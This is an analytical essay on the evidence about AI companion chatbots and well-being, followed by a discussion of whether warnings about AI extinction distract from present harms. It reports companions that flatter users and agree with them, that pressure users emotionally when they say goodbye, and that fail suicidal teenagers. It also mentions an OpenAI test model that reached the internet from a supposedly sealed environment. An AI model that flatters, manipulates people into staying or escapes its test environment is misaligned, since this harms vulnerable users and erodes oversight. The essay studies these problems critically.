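The main evidence comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who gave companionship as their main reason scored about half a standard deviation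 lower on well-being than other users (β = −0.48). If scores follow the usual bell curve, a typical member of that group would feel worse than about two-thirds of the other users. The gap was wider among people who disclosed more, by 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra disclosure.

More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, and with lower well-being only among people seeking companionship. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the work, calls the disclosure result especially striking because opening up to other people tends to go with feeling better. The difference may well arise because disclosure to a companion is one-sided. But people in the worst trouble also have the most to disclose, and researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey taken at a single moment.

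Companions are also *sycophantic*, meaning that they agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested how sycophancy affects people's conflicts in experiments with more than 1,600 participants. Some discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering model, and others with a model that was more willing to disagree. Those who used the flattering model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model more highly and trusted it more, which gives companies a reason to keep their models flattering.

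The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is about the closest thing to a test of Turkle's claim that chatbots change how people treat one another. It partly supports her claim, but it measured only what people intended to do after a short exchange, and nobody has shown that a year of flattery from a chatbot leaves someone with fewer friends.

Some companions make it hard to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the bot answered the goodbye with emotional pressure, such as acting hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing itself grabbing the user's arm. The researchers then tried such replies on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective produced up to fourteen times as much further chat as a plain goodbye, presumably because people who get a plain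 goodbye send almost nothing more. Participants stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and they didn't enjoy it. One of the six apps, built to support well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion can evidently work without them. The apps that use them clearly fail the second test, the comparison with a better design.

Knox and colleagues suggest a slower version of the same problem, in which a relationship with a companion has no natural end. School friends move away and therapy ends, but a companion remains until the user deletes it, and many Replika users report feeling guilty about deleting theirs. One wrote on Reddit that he had begun to worry about what would happen to his Replika if he could no longer talk to her. Knox and colleagues attribute this to causes such as training products to maximize engagement, though they present these links as hypotheses for others to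 test.

Sometimes a company ends the relationship by closing the app. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of Soulmate, whose users described losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

In 2008, Sharkey worried about displacement, meaning that the machine takes the place of people. An hour with a chatbot displaces people only if it would otherwise have been spent with them, rather than on television or sleep. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then surveying them again about a year later, when 439 responded. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, so some people seem to start using it for entertainment and come to use it for friendship.

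People who were more engaged with their chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives an effect of about −0.02, so someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would, by this route, be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being. This effect is tiny, but the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, makes it sound much bigger. Heavy use at the start also did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

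Even the small effect could run the other way, because people who lost touch with friends for some other reason may then have turned to Character.AI. The researchers can't rule this out because they measured time with other people only at the follow-up. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also never answered the second survey. If the people who fared worst were the most likely to drop out, the true effect could be larger.

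The gravest harm would come from a companion responding badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. Developers train their models to recognize such messages and direct the user to a helpline. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this works less reliably in long exchanges than in short ones, because parts of the safety training can degrade. Companions are meant for long exchanges. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most safety tests score one reply at a time, and so miss the risk that builds up when a companion repeatedly gives a harmless-looking reply. For example, a companion might help to isolate a girl by sympathizing every time she says she would rather stay in than see her friends, even though any one of those messages would be kind.

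Common Sense Media asked children who had discussed their feelings with AI whether a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support. Of these children, 39% said yes, rising to 48% among those who were often or sometimes lonely. The others did not all need such support, since some problems, such as annoyance with a maths teacher, are minor.

*Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or judgement that a person finds hard to reduce and that may displace other people. Nguyen and colleagues studied something similar, which they call emotional overreliance. They listed fourteen behaviours that might signal it and looked for them in 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found visible signs of harm, such as distress or withdrawal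 from other people, in twelve conversations (10.5%).

The 63% figure does not show how many companion users are dependent. The list includes things that many people do with a friend, such as coming back for reassurance, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that the behaviours do not establish harm. The donors were volunteers, and half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than about two and a half hours. The twelve harmful conversations are worth taking seriously, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for the millions of people who use these apps.

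### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose companions?

Surveys repeatedly find that people who confide in AI are lonelier than people who don't. As with the cases in Turkle's book, this may be only because lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

Common Sense Media found that, among children who used AI, 45% of the lonely ones had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of the others. That difference alone could produce a gap in loneliness between children who confide in AI and those who don't, even if AI has no effect on loneliness. In a group of 1,000 children who used AI, 450 of them lonely, about 203 of the lonely children and 171 of the others would have confided in it. So 54% of those who confided would be lonely, against 39% of those who did not, a gap of 15 percentage points.

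A third factor can also produce the pattern. A girl whose family moves to a new town may lose her friends and have empty evenings, and the move would explain both her loneliness and her chatbot use. Gallup's team wrote that it cannot determine from its findings whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely, and Kayla Anderson of the JED Foundation told OPB much the same about her own data. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks, based on preliminary data, that loneliness and chatbot use may each influence the other.

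Following the same people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost reported the result under the title *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The researchers also tracked major life events, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), which helps with cases like the girl who moved. This is better evidence than any single survey. But The Star goes too far in calling the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely "a pretty clear no", because researchers can only allow for the events they asked about.

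Researchers can also find a comparison group after the fact. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) compared people's Reddit posts before and after they began to write about AI companions with posts by similar people who never did. The companion users went on to express more grief and to write more about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Someone who joins a forum about Replika may have been about to get worse anyway. People also go to forums to write about their feelings, which would change their language even if their mood stayed the same.

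Random assignment deals with all of this at once. If chance decides who gets the companion, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of lonely people and people who have just moved house, so any later difference is due to the companion or to luck.

The best-known trial came from MIT and OpenAI in March 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These differences had little effect. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, participants were a little less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and socialized a little less.

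The trial's best-known result is that participants who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the required minimum, so this comparison was not randomized and has the same weakness as a survey. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

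Three other trials had more useful comparisons:

- Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no significant difference in the two groups' social lives, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.
- Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned roughly 300 new students to two weeks of texting with a supportive chatbot, texting with another student they had never met, or writing a short journal. Texting with the student reduced loneliness. Texting with the chatbot did about as much as the journal.
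- Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in work with the UK's AI Security Institute, ran month-long trials with 3,532 people in which they turned a model's relationship-seeking behaviour up or down. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks went by, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

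Kirk's result is the most worrying of these, because wanting something more while enjoying it less is a familiar sign of dependence. The researchers caused this effect by changing the product, so users' existing loneliness can't explain it. However, none of the trials found that companions made ordinary adults markedly lonelier.

Trials in which people used a companion for five or ten minutes a day for a month could hardly have detected the effects of the much heavier use that Megan Garcia described. No ethics board would let researchers assign lonely fourteen-year-olds to spend several hours a night on Character.AI for a year. It would be easier to pay heavy users to stop. Economists tried something similar with Facebook in 2018, when they paid people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. We could learn a good deal from a trial like this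 about heavy companion users, for whom the evidence is weakest, although the reaction to Soulmate's closure suggests that some of them would find stopping painful.

### What companions do for people

Some of the best evidence in favour of companions comes from De Freitas, who also exposed the manipulative farewells. In experiments, he and his colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief came back each day over a week of use, and it seemed to depend on whether people felt heard. This needn't conflict with the trials that found no benefit after a month. De Freitas's team asked people how lonely they were just before and just after a session, and a companion could ease loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in the long run.

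Even temporary relief has some value. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions to learn why people take their troubles to a chatbot. Users valued that it was always available and didn't judge them, and that they didn't have to worry about being a burden. That last reason is easy to underrate, since someone who has already called her sister three times this week about her divorce may be right to think her sister needs a break. Other users feared that they were becoming dependent or that the chatbot was encouraging delusions.

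People also say they use chatbots to rehearse conversations, which Turkle regards as a myth they tell themselves. In Common Sense Media's survey, 40% of children who used AI said they had practised conversations or social skills with it, and among lonely children the figure was 46%. This suggests that some children do practise, but whether they go on to have the conversation with a person is unknown.

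In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This is the most striking benefit, but also the hardest to verify, because the students were describing their own minds and nobody can check what would have happened without Replika. Families who believe that a chatbot caused a child's death can't prove what would have happened without it either, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

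Chatbots that clinicians design for treatment have done better in trials than general companions. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth reported a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average for those who used Therabot, far more than for those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, and the developers had no commercial reason to prolong them. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help an unhappy person, and it makes the design of ordinary companions harder to excuse.

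### The deaths and the lawsuits

Even if the average effect is close to zero, a few people can be greatly harmed, and an average can't show what happened to any one child. Three American cases have been particularly prominent.

Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell did the most to test the law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of it proceed. She allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had contributed to Sewell's death.

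Juliana Peralta of Colorado was thirteen when she died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that she had repeatedly told a character on the same app that she was suicidal, and that the character kept her talking without directing her to help or alerting anyone. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, with Garcia, Juliana's parents and other families in Colorado, Texas and New York. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it does not want a jury to hear a mother read out her child's messages, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether the allegations were true.

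The third case concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using it for schoolwork and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of its terms.

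Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. A program can follow its instructions by recommending a helpline a hundred times, yet still leave a boy alone with it by continuing the conversation. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, but not whether he would have lived if it had written something else or if he had never opened an account.

Counting deaths won't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users is more than a million people a week. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes, so there would be deaths even if ChatGPT helped more of them than it hurt. It is easier to compare a chatbot with a better-designed one. A court doesn't need to know how chatbots affect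 a whole country to decide whether a company that knew a child was in danger should have ended the conversation or brought in a human being.

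## How could talk of distant dangers divert attention from present ones?

A court can consider what a company owed a child in danger only if somebody brings a case, and legislators seldom act unless people press them to. If the distraction hypothesis is right, warnings of extinction divert some of that pressure. Most people who propose the hypothesis do so in a sentence or two, so it is hard to know what would count as evidence against it.

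### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the complaint from editorials, blogs and interviews and turned them into a formal argument. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, while calling for self-regulation;
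   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) political leaders concentrate their bills on what AI may do in future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the real harms AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Each part of premise 1 is true only if the effect exists and talk of existential risk causes it. Premise 2 is true only if the effects take something away from work on present harms.

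Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Many academics and others with nothing to sell signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives. Tobacco and energy executives, who also dominated debates about their products, usually played the risks down. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

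Their evidence on how companies steer discussion is weaker. They point out that when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a scandal, so we can learn little from this case about which dangers executives bring up when they can choose the subject.

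They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though their evidence predates the much greater alarm of 2026. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and anyone can check it.

However, the argument Swoboda and colleagues chose to test has two problems. Premise 1 is false if any one of the four effects is missing, yet a critic needs only one effect that does real damage. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much distraction there is. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there could be some, and a single committee hearing on superintelligence instead of chatbots would be enough to make the conclusion true. The interesting question is how much attention present harms lose, and where.

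### What could run short?

People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that as they grow more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. Psychologists call this idea the *finite pool of worry*. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using the arrival of Covid-19. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

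Unlike Covid and climate change, extinction risk from AI and the harms of chatbots belong to the same subject, so someone who becomes interested in one may also become interested in the other. Swoboda and colleagues argue that worries about AI can rise together, because a risk as large as extinction leads people to think about the many ways it could happen. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people did not become less concerned about current harms when Hoes and Gilardi showed them stories about existential risk. They take this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but think it leaves open how political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation are affected.

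Space in the news is more obviously limited than worry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over its direction, warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Evan Hubinger, an engineer still at the company, then estimated at least a 10% chance of this within a decade. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thought both men were sincere. He blamed the media, which never asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Claims that AI will doom or save humanity, he wrote, always get more clicks than claims that it is a useful tool and a "slop factory".

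Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint that November. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that if all the panic is about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He wants people to discuss AI's benefits as well as its harms, including how it could assist workers instead of replacing them, and how it could become a universal tutor although it is now damaging schools.

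Both complaints are plausible, but an extra story about extinction need not replace one about a chatbot, because an editor might drop a story about football instead. Coverage of present harms shrinks only if editors would otherwise have printed more of it, and we can't tell that from clicks alone.

Lawmakers have limited hearings and staff, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worried most about how they spend their time. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024), they complained that executives had met President Biden in 2023 and made "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at an apocalypse. They also accused corporate laboratories of publishing "junk science" that exaggerates what models can do, which people who fear extinction then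 cite to regulators. On this account, distraction also affects what lawmakers believe, so even a legislator with plenty of time could spend it on the wrong problem.

Money and talent are limited too, but whether warnings of catastrophe divert them depends on where they would otherwise have gone. A banker who leaves finance to work on controlling superintelligence takes nothing from research on lonely teenagers, but a child psychologist who switched to that work might. Swoboda and colleagues give an example of a real trade-off. Removing bias and abuse from training data may be a priority for somebody worried about present harms, but useless on some accounts of existential risk.

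Some organizations work on both distant and present dangers. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute was a partner in an October 2026 conference on the psychological effects of chatbots, which was expected to draw more than 75 academics from 45 universities. "We are in a public health emergency," the institute's Dalia Hashad said there. One conference does not show how the institute divides its budget, but it is evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction have no interest in AI companions.

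### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Swoboda and colleagues summarize the 2023 *Nature* editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI and a race between countries to build it, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. The editorial compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and called them "fearmongering narratives".

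*Generative AI is a societal disaster*, an essay in the newsletter Disconnect, makes the stronger accusation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of an existential threat as "a calculated move" to get people to discuss a danger from future machines and overlook the products already on sale. It calls superintelligence a "red herring" that governments have chased.

Altman and the head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and bereaved parents have since sued both OpenAI and Google. A company in that position might well prefer rules for models it hasn't built yet over liability for those it already sells. That makes the motive credible, but it isn't evidence that Altman acted on it or that the warnings diverted attention.

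There are also reasons to doubt the theory. Swoboda and colleagues point out that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it. The Disconnect essay was responding to an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would be an odd demand from people the companies had fooled. The essay also says that governments wanted to look friendly to technology investors, which could explain their reluctance to regulate chatbots even without any talk of superintelligence.

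Companies can also emphasise AI's current problems when it suits them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that these problems deserved full attention, and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. He may have been sincere, as Altman may have been in his warning, but his example shows that a company's interests don't always favour talk of extinction.

Ball also worries that such talk misdirects blame. In 2026 an OpenAI model being tested in a supposedly sealed environment accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports described the model as having "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributed the incident to OpenAI's failure to secure its own test, noting that staff had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

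This kind of distraction could happen even if attention were unlimited. Someone who says that a chatbot talked a boy into killing himself may also overlook the company that decided how the chatbot would respond and for how long. Megan Garcia's lawyers avoided this mistake by arguing that Character.AI had sold a defective product.

### Which critics had companions in mind?

Hanna and Bender write about wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing, among other harms, but don't mention AI companions. Mollick spoke to Mills about jobs, schools and health care. Ball names fraud, sexual images of children, breach of copyright and political deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation. Disconnect discusses people who become dependent on chatbots and young people who kill themselves, but its main example is a fake news video about an Irish presidential candidate.

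Two MIT researchers, Pataranutaporn and Mahari, gave the clearest version of the complaint about companions in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, published in August 2024. They wrote that worries about AI "overemphasize harms arising from subversion rather than seduction". They used "subversion" chiefly for doomsday scenarios in which a system escapes human control, and "seduction" for an AI companion so appealing that people retreat into it from the painful realities of human relationships.

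Pataranutaporn and Mahari also contrasted companions with misinformation, biased decisions about loans and jobs, and disruption of the creative industries. Hanna and Bender, and critics like them, wanted people to discuss these harms instead of extinction. On Pataranutaporn and Mahari's account, both distant dangers and other present harms drew attention away from companions.

They were "struck by the lack of interest" among lawmakers, but lawmakers later took an interest. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by that August. Warnings of extinction grew louder over the same two years, so they didn't stop lawmakers from noticing AI companions, though they could still have delayed or weakened the response.

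### Does a small chance of catastrophe deserve attention anyway?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it was aiming for a risk of one in 100,000, but its engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100.

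Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone should be lower than the risk in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He doesn't say whether a flight would correspond to a year of AI development, the release of one model, or something else. This hardly matters for some estimates. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher than one in 10 million. If he had overestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, it would still be a thousand times higher than the aviation figure.

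A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that if tiny chances count, anyone can demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but says that the chances people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that some of the field's leading scientists are raising the alarm.

I think Price successfully rebuts the demand to stop talking about extinction, but the distraction hypothesis could still be true. A justified warning can draw effort away from something else, much as a real fire can keep an ambulance from reaching someone having a heart attack. His rule sets a minimum amount of scrutiny for a danger but leaves open how much more it should get. He recognizes that time and money are limited, and recommends wasting less of them by having a single community study short-term and long-term risks together.

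His rule also supports concern about AI companions, because weaker social skills across a whole generation would be a large enough harm to deserve scrutiny even if they seemed unlikely.

### More attention in total, but a smaller share

The attention that present harms get is the total attention to AI multiplied by their share of it. Suppose the press and politicians give AI 20 units of attention one year, and 90% of it, or 18 units, goes to present harms. The next year, amid loud warnings of extinction, the total rises to 60 units and the share for present harms falls to 50%, so they get 30 units. A critic of the warnings could truthfully say that the share for present harms has almost halved, and a defender could truthfully say that these harms get two-thirds more attention than before.

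For attention to present harms to fall, their share has to shrink by a larger factor than the total grows. If the total goes from T₀ to T₁ and the share from s₀ to s₁, attention falls only when

T₁ × s₁ < T₀ × s₀, or equivalently s₁ < s₀ × T₀ / T₁.

In the example, the total has tripled, so present harms would get less attention than the year before only if their share fell below 0.9 × 20 / 60 = 0.3, or 30%.

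But the year before is the wrong comparison. AI might have become bigger news anyway, because of a new model or a lawsuit over a child's death. To find out what the warnings did, one has to compare the second year with the same year in a world without them. The table adds two such worlds, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Total attention to AI | Share for present harms | Attention to present harms |
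|---|---|---|---|
| The year before | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| The next year, with the warnings | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| The next year without them, if AI becomes big news anyway | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| The next year without them, if little else happens | 25 | 90% | 22.5 |

If AI would have become big news anyway, the warnings left present harms with 15 fewer units of attention than they would otherwise have had, even though attention to those harms rose. If little would have changed without the warnings, they gave present harms 7.5 more units. The warnings made no difference if total attention without them would have been about 33 units, because present harms would have received 90% of that, or 30 units, the same as with the warnings.

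Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's finding that interest in the ethics of AI held steady or grew while existential risk gained attention. The finding shows that interest didn't collapse, but it compares one period with an earlier one, so it can't rule out that interest would have grown faster without the warnings. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads a warning. Researchers can't do this with parliaments, so the evidence about lawmakers will probably always be weaker than the evidence about readers.

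Companions could also get less attention even if present harms as a whole got more. Attention to present harms could rise from 18 to 30 units while attention to companions fell, if deepfakes and job losses together gained more than 12 units.

### Companion harms could crowd out catastrophe too

This arithmetic works in both directions, so people who fear superintelligence could complain that talk of chatbots diverts attention from it. A named child who has died and a grieving mother are easier to show on television than a machine nobody has built, and politicians find it hard to oppose protecting children.

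The policy writer Leicht made an argument of this type in *AI & Child Safety* in the autumn of 2025, after Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI. He expected politicians to turn to narrow measures, such as age limits and special modes for children, and AI companies to support them because they would end the pressure for regulation. He thought politicians should instead use the moment to pass broader rules for the most advanced systems, including rules on their power to persuade adults. Somebody who thinks preventing extinction should come first could use the same reasoning, though Leicht himself was not arguing for that priority.

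He also thinks narrow laws would fail children. Children can lie about their age or move to worse products. When Britain brought in its Online Safety Act, downloads of software that disguises a user's location surged. Once an age limit is in force, a company can blame the child or the parents for getting around it.

In Leicht's mechanism, a law satisfies the public and the pressure for anything more disappears, which is different from competition for news space. The 2023 promises to President Biden, which Hanna and Bender complained about, could have worked the same way with the dangers reversed. If these voluntary commitments on extreme risks persuaded people that the government had dealt with AI, they would have relieved the pressure to deal with discrimination or, later, with AI companions.

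There is some evidence that attention to catastrophe can fall, but it doesn't link the fall to concern about companions. Brookings noted that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025, after emphasizing safety at international meetings in the two previous years. The summit was six months before the Raines sued.

Concern for children may even help people who fear catastrophe. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media says that this concern got people talking about safety when the conversation had been about beating China. His organization backed a California proposal that would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit, as makers of car seats must. Both groups could build on a law that requires outside testing, although auditors who know how to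 test whether a chatbot endangers a teenager would not necessarily know how to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage told Transformer that he was glad of the interest in child safety but worried about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. He would prefer general requirements for transparency and auditing that also cover the risks to children. This would be a sensible compromise, but parents have reason to worry, since a general law may take years longer to pass than a ban on romantic chatbots for minors.

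### How much of the quarrel is about the size of the risks?

Much of the dispute over whether distant dangers distract from present ones is probably about which dangers deserve more attention. Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. Nobody would call a house fire a distraction from a dripping tap, because the fire is more urgent.

Hanna and Bender call the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a "fantasy". If they are right, any time a legislator spends on it is wasted, even if plenty remains for other problems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even the 50% share in the example would be far too little for a danger that threatens everyone, including every child who uses a companion. The two pairs could therefore agree on how attention is divided and still disagree about whether that division is a problem.

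Evidence about AI can change this dispute. In 2024 Hanna and Bender dismissed the distant danger partly on the grounds that language models cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers. Language models have since proved major theorems, so that reason is gone, though others remain. Better evidence about companions would matter just as much. If a good trial showed that heavy use had little lasting effect on teenagers, there would be less present harm for warnings of extinction to distract people from.

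Even if people agreed on the size of each danger, they would still have to decide where extra effort does the most good. A legislature may be able to make chatbots safer for children within a year but have no idea how to control a superintelligence. It could then reasonably start with the chatbots, even if it thought them the smaller danger. Agreement would not satisfy Mollick either. He already accepts that people should worry about the apocalypse, but complains that the worry leaves no room for anything else. Whether it does depends on how people and institutions respond to warnings.

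## Do warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments testing the distraction hypothesis. They showed people news headlines about AI and then asked them to rate its dangers. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. This is the most direct evidence so far against the hypothesis as it applies to individuals. However, one result supports the hypothesis, and the study did not cover the present harms that worry Turkle or Megan Garcia.

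### Five headlines and three questions

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They enrolled 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Nobody took part twice. Before each experiment they registered their hypotheses publicly, so that they could not later present a convenient comparison as the one they had planned.

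They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about harms AI does now, the third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every subject.

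Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- *Capability* was how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood* was how likely they thought the problem was to occur within ten years.
- *Impact* was how significant they thought it would be if it did occur.

The February experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that people might base their answers on how probable a harm was, how bad it was, or both, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in May and used all three measures in June. Someone could easily think, for example, that biased hiring software is almost certain but not very serious, and that extinction is very unlikely but as serious as a harm can be.

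In the June experiment, people rated existential risks lower than present harms on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about the same on impact, which is odd because an event that killed everyone should get the top score. Some participants were probably reporting how worried they felt instead of the size of the harm, which is a reason not to read the impact scores too literally.

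### The awkward result

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
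| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Each change is a regression coefficient, which in an experiment like this is essentially one group's average rating minus the other's. If the control group rated the impact of present harms at 7.50 out of 10 on average, a coefficient of −0.42 would mean that those who read about extinction rated it at 7.08. That could happen if 42 in every 100 people gave a rating one point lower and the rest did not change theirs. A drop of 0.42 is a little under 5% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top.

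A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the effects existed, we should expect three or four tests to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

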